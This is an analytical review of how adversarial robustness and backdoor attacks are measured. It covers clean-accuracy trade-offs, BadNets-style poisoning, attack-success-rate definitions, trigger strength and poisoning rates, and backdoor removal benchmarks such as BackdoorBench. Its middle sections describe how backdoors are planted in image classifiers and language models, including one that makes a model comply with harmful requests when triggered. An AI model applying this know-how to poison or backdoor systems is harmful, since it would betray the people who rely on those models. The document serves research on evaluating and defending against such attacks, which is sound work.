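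Even when a robust model is compared with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the accuracy drop depends on how the ordinary model was trained. RobustBench includes an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.2 points below the *VanillaBench* figure for the same architecture. The surest solution is to train both versions under the same conditions. This is feasible on a large scale, since *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov, 2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinary ones of the same architectures, though to study their filters rather than their accuracy.

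### What the averages mix together

Each average gives every leaderboard entry equal weight, whether or not anyone would use it. The largest drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54.77 points, comes from a five-layer network built for certification. Four other entries lost clean accuracy for almost no robustness, with robust accuracies below 2%. One of these, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy and 1.35% robust accuracy, has the smallest drop of any exact match on the track, at 2.18 points. A ranking by drop alone would therefore put it ahead of a WideResNet-28-10 with 63.89% robust accuracy and a drop of 2.31 points.

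The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points in clean accuracy, compared with 12.0 for all 98. Across the leaderboard, the most robust models also tend to have higher clean accuracy. This doesn't show that robustness has no effect on clean accuracy, because those models also had more data and larger networks. Of two WideResNet-70-16 networks that RobustBench lists from the same 2020 paper, the one trained with extra data has 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy, compared with 85.29% and 57.14% for the one trained without it. The leaderboard doesn't count synthetic images, such as those used for its top model, as extra data.

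The averages also include old methods. On ImageNet, average clean accuracy is 60.3% for the robust models from 2020 and 77.4% for those from 2024. *VanillaBench* includes no models newer than 2024, so it can't show how much the latest methods reduce clean accuracy.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without attacks, so that only the training differed. They tested each robust version at the L∞ budget used in its training.

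| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.20% | – | 0.00% at 8/255 |
| Attacked images, 2/255 | 89.64% | 2.6 points | 69.92% |
| Attacked images, 4/255 | 86.54% | 5.7 points | 57.79% |
| Attacked images, 8/255 | 79.57% | 12.6 points | 41.93% |
| Half clean, half attacked, 8/255 | 84.72% | 7.5 points | 37.56% |

The drop in clean accuracy grows steeply with the perturbation budget, so an average drop means little unless the budget is stated. At 8/255, mixing clean images into the training data recovers 5.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.4 points of robust accuracy. This trade-off appears within one architecture and one dataset, but a comparison across the leaderboard does not show it.

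### Two opposite findings on ImageNet

Two earlier studies examined whether more accurate networks are easier or harder to fool. Both used ImageNet networks with no defence, so neither measured how much robust training lowers clean accuracy.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, tested eight networks with error rates from 43.2% (AlexNet) to 25.1% (ResNet-152). They chose 10,000 training images that all eight classified correctly. Their attacks computed a direction once from the gradient, then moved the image along that line until the predicted label changed. The more accurate networks generally needed larger perturbations. For one photograph of a tiger shark, fooling ResNet-152 required changing some colour values by 9 on a 255-step scale, compared with 1 for VGG-16.

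Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, reached the opposite conclusion from 18 networks. They used 1,000 validation images, left out those that the network under test had misclassified, and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a randomly chosen wrong label. Their attacks recomputed the gradient at every step. For L∞ perturbations, with colour values running from 0 to 1, they fitted the line

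distance = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate)

AlexNet's error rate of 43.1% gives a distance of about 9.6/255, and the 17.3% of NASNet, the most accurate network, gives 2.8/255.

This line is weaker evidence than it looks, because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the 18 networks. These six were on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network was both more accurate and more robust. Along the frontier, robustness must fall as accuracy rises, by definition. The fit shows how steep the fall is, but it would slope downwards even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated across the full set. One network off the frontier, a small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy, was among the easiest to fool. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to L∞ attacks and mostly more accurate, which agrees with the 2016 result.

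The frontier does show that the most accurate network wasn't the most robust, so a disagreement remains. The choice of networks can't explain all of it, because both studies included AlexNet, two VGG networks, GoogLeNet and ResNets of three depths. The measure can't either, because both used the size of the perturbation. Selecting images that every network classifies correctly doesn't explain it, because Su and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated their test on 327 such images.

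The attacks are the most likely cause. A search along one line misses errors in other directions, so it can greatly overstate the distance for a network whose loss curves sharply. Su and colleagues found that a one-step attack reached its target label less than 3% of the time, while repeated steps nearly always succeeded. Their distances are therefore more reliable for the question they asked. But the nearest wrong label is usually closer than a random one, and ranking networks by these two distances can give different orders. Rozsa and colleagues also attacked images that the networks had seen in training. The studies differ in too many ways to tell from the published results how much each difference contributed.

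Neither study gives robust accuracy, because both left out images that a network misclassified before the attack. A network could need larger perturbations than another on the images it gets right and still have lower robust accuracy if it misclassifies more images before the attack.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that some problems have no classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. In their example, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label.

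Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging all of them reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 shifts the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is too large for this attacker to flip, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

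If a classifier's clean error rate is δ, its robust accuracy in this example is at most 19δ. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 19% at 99% clean accuracy, or 76% at 96%. More training data doesn't raise this limit, which applies even when the exact probabilities are known.

The proof requires a budget large enough to make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Even an ideal classifier, shown only the altered input, would then usually choose the attacker's label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that the usual budgets are too small to make real images from different classes overlap in this way. They measured the L∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54/255, far more than twice the usual budget of 8/255.

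If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. An attacked image has moved at most r from its own class, so it is still at least r from every other. The other three datasets that Yang and colleagues tested were also well separated, after they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images in two of them.

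But the rule requires knowing every possible member of each class. A new photograph of a dog may be far from all the cats in the training set and even further from all the dogs. The argument shows that a robust and accurate classifier can exist, but not how to learn one from 50,000 images. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that, even on well-separated data, learning a robust linear classifier can take more examples as the number of input features grows, while learning an ordinary one doesn't.

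The experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest a problem with learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the accuracy of TRADES from 84.46% to 84.69% on clean images and from 48.58% to 52.32% under a ten-step PGD attack. With standard adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.4 points. The clean accuracy of all these networks remained at least seven points below the ordinary network's 93.81%.

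More data could help if the trade-off comes from the difficulty of learning a robust model. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) constructs a problem in which the loss of clean accuracy shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues saw the reverse on real images, where adversarial training could improve clean accuracy with few examples but lowered it with many. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images for the robust one to learn from. The method provably removes the trade-off in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set, though this is a weaker result than matching the clean accuracy of an ordinary network.

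Combining networks can also give much higher clean accuracy for a small loss of robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench. The leading single network there has 75.22% and 42.66%. The mixture's clean accuracy is therefore 7.9 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.9 points lower, although its ordinary network benefits from extra data.

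At the usual perturbation budgets for images, the evidence favours Yang and colleagues. The drop in clean accuracy varies with the data and the training method, and no proof shows that a drop is unavoidable. But eliminating it in practice has been difficult, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle.

Recent results also show that the trade-off doesn't appear in every comparison. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) gave clean images more weight in training. For a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56% and accuracy under attack at 8/255 fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. For a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77% and accuracy under attack rose from 43.45% to 44.85%. Differences this small could be due to chance, so it would take several training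 runs of each network to tell whether the ResNet-18 really improved on both measures.

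## Experiments that plant a backdoor

Unlike robust training, a backdoor may cost no clean accuracy, so researchers measure one by planting it themselves with a known trigger. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Train one network on honest data.
2. Poison a small share of the data by adding the trigger to some examples and giving them the attacker's label, then train a second network in the same way.
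3. Test both networks on clean inputs. The difference is the clean accuracy drop from poisoning.
4. Add the trigger to the test inputs and test both networks again.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Whether or not the labels are correct, the experiment gives four results, because it tests networks trained with and without the backdoor on both clean and triggered inputs. The easiest result to leave out is that of the network without the backdoor on triggered inputs, which shows how much harm the trigger does on its own.

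### BadNets

This kind of experiment goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They added a bright pixel to a corner of some MNIST digits and trained 90 networks, one for each way of misreading one digit as another. On clean digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor, and in some cases 0.05 points below it. On digits with the added pixel, the reported error was at most 0.09%. They measured this error against the attacker's labels, so a low figure means the attack nearly always worked. Against the true labels, the error on the same images would be at least 99.91%.

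Another experiment in the paper uses the opposite convention. It measures accuracy against the true labels, so low accuracy again means the attack succeeded. The network sorts US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and the trigger is a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker gave each poisoned sign a randomly chosen wrong label, aiming to cause any mistake rather than a particular one.

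| | Honest network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Signs with the yellow square | 82.0% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy drop | 8.0 points | 85.1 points |

Guessing at random among three classes would give about 33% accuracy, so a network that scores 1.3% has learned to avoid the right answer. The network without the backdoor also lost 8 points of accuracy, because the square makes signs harder to read. *BadBone* (2026) calls the untargeted measure "misclassification rate" and keeps "ASR" for targeted backdoors, which prevents some of this confusion.

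A small drop in average clean accuracy can obscure a larger drop in one class. In a targeted version of the attack, a picture of a bomb made the network label 94.2% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average clean accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when a user retrains part of the network for another task. They retrained the final layers of the backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network had 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. When they started from a US network without a backdoor, accuracy was 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones, a drop of 2.5 points.

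The larger drop reported in the abstract, 25%, comes from a strengthened version of the backdoor. Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20. After retraining, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. The accuracy on triggered signs was 25.1 points below the honest network's on the same signs, and 23.2 points below the backdoored network's own accuracy on clean signs. Strengthening the backdoor also made it easier to notice, since clean accuracy was now 4.4 points below the honest network's.

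### Which inputs count

The same results can give several attack success rates. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attacker's target is "deer". Without the trigger, the backdoored network correctly labels 810 of the 900 images from other classes. With the trigger, it labels 630 of those 900 images as "deer", including all 90 that it mislabeled without the trigger. It also labels all 100 deer images correctly. The last two columns show the scores for a network with no errors and no backdoor, and for a backdoor that never fails.

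| Images counted | Calculation | ASR | Perfect honest network | Perfect backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 730 ÷ 1,000 | 73% | 10% | 100% |
| Other classes only | 630 ÷ 900 | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Other classes, correct before the trigger | 540 ÷ 810 | 66.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Successes from other classes, divided by all images | 630 ÷ 1,000 | 63% | 0% | 90% |

*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) measures attack success rate (ASR) only on inputs from classes other than the target, as *BITE* does. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also requires the backdoored model to be correct on the input before the trigger is added, which excludes errors unrelated to the backdoor. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) leaves target-class images out of the successes but keeps them in the total, so its ASR can't exceed 90% with ten classes of equal size, or 50% with two.

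The choice matters most when there are few classes. If q is the target class's share of the test set, and the trigger leaves those images with their correct label, then:

ASR over all images = q + (1 − q) × ASR over other classes

With two equal classes, an ASR of 70% over the other class becomes 85% over all images, and a perfect honest network scores 50%.

For attacks aimed at a single source class, Dey and Islam count only the 1,000 test images of that class. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) reports an ASR for each class and a mean over all classes except the target, so readers can see whether the attack works better on some classes than on others.

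A paper may also require the network to be confident in the target class. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition networks and counted a success only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85. Without that threshold, the ASR for the same networks would have been the same or higher.

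### The clean-model baseline

The clean-model baseline can change how two attacks compare. Dey and Islam's truck-to-deer attack had an ASR of 99.7% and their dog-to-cat attack 94.7%, a gap of 5 points. Subtracting the baselines of 0.1% and 6.1% widens the gap to 11 points.

Sun and Dai report no such baseline, although some of their tasks need one. On NCI1, a two-class dataset of chemical compounds, their network without a backdoor has a clean accuracy of only 64.6%. If its errors are evenly split between the classes, it already assigns about 35% of the non-target class to the target class. An older attack used for comparison has an ASR of 57.6% on this dataset, and more than half of that could be ordinary error. On the AIDS dataset, where the network without a backdoor has a clean accuracy of 97.85%, the older attack has an ASR of only 19.6%.

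The baseline can be much higher when the trigger changes the whole input. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied text classifiers with triggers that rewrite a text in a certain style, such as that of the Bible, or with a certain sentence structure. They propose a corrected measure, with both models tested on the same triggered texts:

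ASR difference = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model|

The table gives some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model. SST-2 contains film reviews, HateSpeech contains forum posts, and OLID contains tweets. The last column is the difference divided by the largest possible increase, which is 100% minus the clean model's ASR.

| Trigger and dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference | Share of possible increase |
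|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style, HateSpeech | 89.55% | 90.67% | 1.1 points | 11% |
| Bible style, SST-2 | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.7 points | 74% |
| Sentence structure, SST-2 | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.7 points | 98% |
| Sentence structure, OLID | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.4 points | 99% |
| Inserted words, SST-2 | 8.92% | 100% | 91.1 points | 100% |

These differences come from subtracting the two ASRs. The paper's own table of style differences repeats the Bible results for all four writing styles, and gives 0.12 for BERT on HateSpeech where the subtraction gives 1.12.

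Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the high baselines. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, which they detected in 21.1% of the SST-2 texts rewritten as poetry. It can also change the meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one. When a clean model correctly gives this label, its answer still counts as a successful attack in the ASR.

### Does subtraction isolate the trigger's effect?

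On HateSpeech, the clean model's ASR is almost the same as the backdoored model's 90.67%, so ASR alone seriously overstates the backdoor's strength. The ASR difference corrects this.

However, a high baseline limits how large the difference can be. The Bible-style backdoor adds only 14.7 points on SST-2, but the most it could have added was 20. If the poisoned model still misclassifies every text that the clean model did, the backdoor causes errors on about 74% of the remaining texts. By this measure, the backdoor is fairly strong on SST-2 and still weak on HateSpeech. I would report both models' ASRs so that readers can calculate either measure.

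Taking the absolute value in the formula is a mistake, and the sign should be kept. Without the sign, a fall in ASR from 80% to 60% after poisoning gives 20 points, the same as a rise from 80% to 100%. The two models also come from separate training runs, so a difference of about a point could be due to chance.

A baseline from one paper can't be used to correct an ASR from another. *BITE* tested a Bible-style trigger on SST-2, with 1% of the training data poisoned and all labels left correct, and found an ASR of 17.0%. Shen and colleagues found an ASR of about 80% on a clean model, yet poisoning a model shouldn't make it more resistant to the attack. The two experiments may have used different target labels or different settings for the rewriting, but the published figures aren't enough to explain the conflict.

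### Missing triggers and wrong triggers

Besides the clean-model baseline, which is tested on inputs with the trigger, an experiment can include a control that tests the backdoored model on inputs without it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this control on models that write text by filling in blanks. For one attack, it tested eight settings with 100 prompts each. In seven of them, the poisoned models gave the attacker's output 0% to 4% of the time without the trigger. In the eighth, where the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, it complied 89% of the time with the trigger and 18% without. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's ordinary behaviour.

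Subtracting the honest network's accuracy drop from the backdoored network's combines the two controls. For the random-target attack on traffic signs, the trigger lowered accuracy by 85.1 points in the backdoored network and 8.0 in the honest one, so the backdoor accounts for about 77 points. The same calculation gives 10.8 points for the original Swedish network.

Neither control shows how specific the trigger is. A backdoor that responds to any pair of glasses would go off by accident all the time, and its owner would soon notice. Chen and colleagues therefore tested their face-recognition networks with the wrong trigger:

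wrong-trigger ASR = images with a different trigger given the target label ÷ images with a different trigger, leaving out those of the target person

The result was 0% in every test, including those where the right and wrong triggers were different pairs of glasses. Chen and colleagues dropped the 0.85 confidence threshold for this control, so a match at any confidence would have counted. The network chose among 1,283 people, so a random answer would be the target less than 0.1% of the time. A result of 0% is therefore unremarkable for a pattern that looks nothing like the trigger. The tests with similar glasses are more informative, but they cover only the glasses that the researchers tried.

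### Poisoning rate

ASR usually rises with the share of training data that the attacker poisons, then levels off near its maximum. Some attacks reach that level with far less poisoned data than others. The table includes results for models that summarize computer code, from *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), and for text classifiers, from *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025). The CIFAR-10 result is from *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label attack on images.

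| Task | Share of training data poisoned | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 0.01% | 0% |
| Code summaries | 0.1% | Above 80% in most tests |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04% (20 images) | 93.0%, mean of ten targets |
| NCI1, Sun and Dai's attack | 1% | 74.0% |
| NCI1, Sun and Dai's attack | 3% | 96.1% |
| NCI1, Sun and Dai's attack | 7% | 99.9% |
| HateSpeech | 0.5% | 0% |
| HateSpeech | 10% | About 60% |

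For the code models, an experiment that starts at a poisoning rate of 1% would miss the whole rise in attack success rate (ASR). Fixed triggers usually worked better on these models than triggers built from grammar rules, which usually worked better than triggers written by a language model. With a trigger written by a language model, one code model had an ASR of only 9.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

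Clean accuracy often changes little as the poisoning rate rises. The text classifiers stayed at around 90% at every rate, and in Sun and Dai's experiments on NCI1, clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points. Heavy poisoning can still lower it, however. In one of Chen and colleagues' attacks, clean accuracy fell from 97.8% without poisoning to 97.1% with 577 poisoned images and 95.6% with 1,154.

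A low poisoning rate can also make an attack look subtler than it is. Chen and colleagues reached an ASR of around 90% with 57 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000, a rate of 0.01%. But all 57 were labeled as the same person. If that person had the dataset's average of about 470 images, the poisoned images would make up about a tenth of those with the target's label. Similarly, a clean-label attack that poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 alters 10% of the target class.

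### Trigger strength

The attacker can use one trigger strength in training and another at test time. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern into each image with the formula

triggered image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × original image

The table gives the ASRs for a pattern of random noise.

| Poisoned images | α in training | Test α = 0.1 | Test α = 0.2 | Test α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.1 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
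| 115 | 0.2 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 1,154 | 0.1 | 44.90% | 95.63% | 100% |
| 1,154 | 0.2 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

A stronger trigger at test time always helps the attacker. With 115 poisoned images, a stronger trigger in training also helps if the test trigger is strong. However, strengthening the training trigger makes the network less sensitive to a faint test trigger. With 1,154 poisoned images and a test strength of 0.1, doubling the training strength cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 45% to 14%.

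Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, explain this mathematically. Their α is the size of the pattern that the attacker adds to each poisoned training example, and the trigger at test time stays fixed. For a linear model trained with squared error on data from two bell-shaped clusters, they proved that the model's sensitivity to the trigger is approximately

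sensitivity = Aα ÷ (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The sensitivity rises with α, peaks at √(B/C) and then falls. ASR follows the same pattern. When the poisoning rate is low, C is nearly proportional to it, so poisoning four times as many examples roughly halves the best training strength.

Suppose the model must add 5 points to the target's score for each poisoned example, and the number of points it adds equals a weight times the trigger's strength. If the training trigger has a strength of 10, a weight of 0.5 is enough, and a test trigger of strength 0.5 adds only 0.25 points. If the training trigger has a strength of 2, the model needs a weight of 2.5, and the same test trigger adds 1.25 points. A training strength of 0.1 would need a weight of 50, which the usual penalty on large weights prevents the model from learning.

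Flynn and colleagues found the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, averaged over 25 runs. Clean accuracy kept rising as the training trigger got stronger, because strongly marked examples interfere less with learning the real classes. An attacker who makes the training trigger too strong can therefore get a backdoor that is harder to notice but works less often.

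### Source and target class

The choice of target class can matter as much as the choice of attack. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tested a clean-label version of BadNets on CIFAR-100 with nine target classes. The attack success rate (ASR) was 46.57% for one target and 96.28% for another. The paper's improvements raised the ASR by 21 points for one target and lowered it by 3 for another, so a test on a single target could have favoured either the original or the improved attack.

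*Checkerboard* averages its results over target classes, using all ten on CIFAR-10. An average is a fairer summary than the result for one target, but it should be reported with the individual results because an attacker can choose the target that works best.

Dey and Islam varied the source and target classes together, changing 1,500 labels each time. ASR was 99.7% for truck to deer, 99.4% for car to truck, 94.7% for dog to cat and 94.4% for cat to dog. The rates were lower between dogs and cats, so classes that look alike don't necessarily make a backdoor easier to plant.

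### A reproduction that failed

Dey and Islam first repeated two published versions of FLIP, the attack that changes only labels, on the same dataset and type of network. One version uses a faint wave as its trigger, and the other uses a small, bright patch.

| Trigger | Published clean accuracy | Repeated clean accuracy | Published ASR | Repeated ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 89.87% | 89.47% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
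| Patch | 89.91% | 89.94% | 99.9% | 32.4% |

The patch attack failed to reproduce even though its clean accuracy matched the original to within 0.03 points. Matching clean accuracy suggests that the training worked as intended, but it is not evidence that the backdoor worked.

The result doesn't refute the published 99.9%. Dey and Islam put a patch in one corner of the image, whereas the published attack put patches in all four, and they say the two tests aren't directly comparable. One patch changes about a quarter as many pixels, and a weaker trigger could explain the whole gap. The 32.4% also comes from a single training run, while the wave result is an average of three. Repeating the test with patches in all four corners would show whether the weaker trigger caused the gap.

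Dey and Islam drew no conclusions about defences from the patch attack. Its ASR was 32.4% without a defence, so even stopping it completely would have been little evidence that a defence could stop the attack that reached 99.9%.

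## Experiments on removing backdoors

To test a backdoor defence, a researcher takes a network with a known, planted backdoor, measures its performance on a set of test images, applies the defence, and measures it again on the same images. The researcher uses the trigger for scoring, but the defence has to work without access to it.

Some defences repair a trained network, usually with a small set of clean images. Fine-tuning trains the network a little further on those images, and fine-pruning does the same after removing neurons that clean images rarely activate. Other defences search the training data for poisoned examples, delete them and retrain the network.

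### Three rates, before and after

In a hypothetical test, a backdoored network labels 950 of 1,000 triggered photographs of trucks "deer". With one defence, it labels 30 of them "deer", 900 "truck" and 70 something else. With another, it labels 30 "deer", 400 "truck" and 570 something else. Both defences cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 3%, but triggered accuracy is 90% with the first and 40% with the second. If the images were road signs, the second network would still be dangerous, even though it rarely gives the attacker's label.

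The third rate is clean accuracy, because a defence can also stop an attack by ruining the network's accuracy on clean inputs. A low attack success rate (ASR) after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Studies cited in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) have shown that a suppressed backdoor can stay dormant and return later.

*BackdoorBench* turned this test into a common protocol, with shared code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. It reports all three rates for 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, network and poisoning rate.

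It found that heavier poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove. With fine-tuning and similar defences, the attack success rate that remains after the defence first rises with the poisoning rate and then falls sharply. In one attack, the backdoored network already labelled 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly when the poisoning rate was 5%, so fine-tuning changed it little. At a rate of 10%, it labelled only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it more. Another defence, ABL, first isolates suspicious training images. Of the 500 images it isolated, none were poisoned at the 5% rate and all were at the 10% rate, so a test at 10% alone would have missed the failure at 5%.

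Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, found that the poisoning rate made little difference to most of the 16 repair methods they tested. They used rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, while *BackdoorBench* went down to 0.1%, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Recovery and the number of classes

*BackdoorBench* found that the gap between 100% and the sum of ASR and triggered accuracy grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It suggests that the true label is harder to recover when there are more classes.

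But ordinary mistakes also contribute to the gap. The last column of the table shows roughly how large the gap would be if a defence removed the backdoor completely and left only the network's normal errors.

| Dataset | Classes | Normal clean accuracy | Gap from normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.65% | 6 points |
| GTSRB | 43 | 98.11% | 2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.97% | 29 points |
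| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 57.81% | 42 points |

Much of the increase on the last two datasets could therefore come from their difficulty. Comparing CIFAR-10 with GTSRB gives better evidence, because networks make fewer ordinary errors on GTSRB but the gap is larger there.

Dunnett and colleagues adjust for ordinary accuracy. They call triggered accuracy "recovery accuracy" and calculate

recovery difference ratio = (clean accuracy before repair − triggered accuracy after repair) ÷ clean accuracy before repair

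A ratio of zero means the repaired network classifies triggered images as accurately as it classified clean ones before the repair. If clean accuracy was 58% before the repair and triggered accuracy is 29% after it, the ratio is 50%. For most of the methods that Dunnett and colleagues examined closely, the median ratio was worse on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, and worse still on Tiny ImageNet. This supports the finding in *BackdoorBench*, although they used a modified version of the same software. Neither study isolates the effect of the number of classes, because the datasets also differ in their images and in the number of training examples per class. Training on 10, 50 and 100 classes from one dataset would be a cleaner test.

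Newer methods have made the least progress in recovering the true label. In 122,236 experiments by Dunnett and colleagues, most methods did no better overall than fine-tuning and fine-pruning, both introduced in 2018. Two newer methods, FT-SAM and SAU, had a lower median attack success rate than fine-tuning, but they reduced clean accuracy more and still recovered the true label poorly.

### Two composite scores

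Three rates per defence are awkward to rank, so *BackdoorBench* also combines them into single scores. The better known is the Defence Effectiveness Rate (DER), which first appeared in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), the paper that introduced FT-SAM:

DER = (max(0, ASR drop) − max(0, clean accuracy drop) + 1) ÷ 2

Both drops are fractions, measured from the backdoored network to the repaired one. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 puts the score between 0 and 1. If a defence does nothing, both drops are zero and it scores 0.5, so a DER of 0.6 is only 0.1 better than no defence.

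The highest possible DER depends on the attack. If ASR is only 30% before the defence, it can't drop by more than 30 points, so even a perfect defence scores (0.30 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.65. A defence that lowers ASR from 95% to only 60% scores higher, at 0.675, if clean accuracy doesn't fall. An average DER over several attacks therefore depends partly on how well those attacks worked before the defence.

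DER also treats a point of ASR as worth exactly a point of clean accuracy. The table compares two hypothetical defences on the same backdoored network. It includes the Robust Improvement Rate (RIR), which *BackdoorBench* introduced to measure recovery:

RIR = (max(0, triggered accuracy gain) − max(0, clean accuracy drop) + 1) ÷ 2

| | No defence | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 82% | 92% |
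| ASR | 95% | 5% | 25% |
| Triggered accuracy | 4% | 60% | 70% |
| DER | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| RIR | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

X has the better DER because it cuts ASR by 20 points more than Y and loses only 10 points of clean accuracy. Y has the better RIR because it restores more true labels without losing clean accuracy. Someone who mainly wants to stop the model from predicting the attacker's chosen label might prefer X, but a user who is rarely attacked would probably prefer Y. The choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, which neither score measures.

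RIR has a similar upper limit. A defence can rarely raise triggered accuracy above clean accuracy, so if triggered accuracy starts at zero, a perfect repair has an RIR of about 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet. If the trigger often failed before the defence, triggered accuracy was already fairly high, which leaves less room for improvement.

A defence can even raise DER by destroying the network. Suppose that a repaired CIFAR-10 network labels every image "frog", which isn't the attacker's target. ASR falls from 95% to zero and clean accuracy from 92% to 10%, so DER is 0.565, higher than if the defence had done nothing. On Tiny ImageNet, where there is less clean accuracy to lose, the same failure scores 0.69. The ruined CIFAR-10 network's RIR is only about 0.13.

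*Pick your Poison* (2023) avoids the exchange rate by fixing a limit on the loss of clean accuracy and reporting the lowest ASR that a defence can reach within that limit. In its example, the network starts at 95% accuracy and the defence stops when accuracy falls below 93%. With this two-point limit, Y would qualify in the table above and X would not. The choice of limit is still a matter of judgement, but readers can see what it is.

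Many papers call a defence successful when ASR falls below a threshold. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) uses 20%, Song and colleagues use 10%, and Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, use 5%. A defence that leaves ASR at 8% would meet the first two thresholds but not the third. On Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat task, even a network without a backdoor would fail the 5% test, because the clean-model baseline is 6.1%.

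### A gain that came from poor training

Clean accuracy sometimes rises after a defence, which makes the repair seem to improve the model. DER does not count these gains, because max(0, …) turns a negative drop into zero, so anyone who reads only the score will miss them. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to a setting in *BackdoorBench*.

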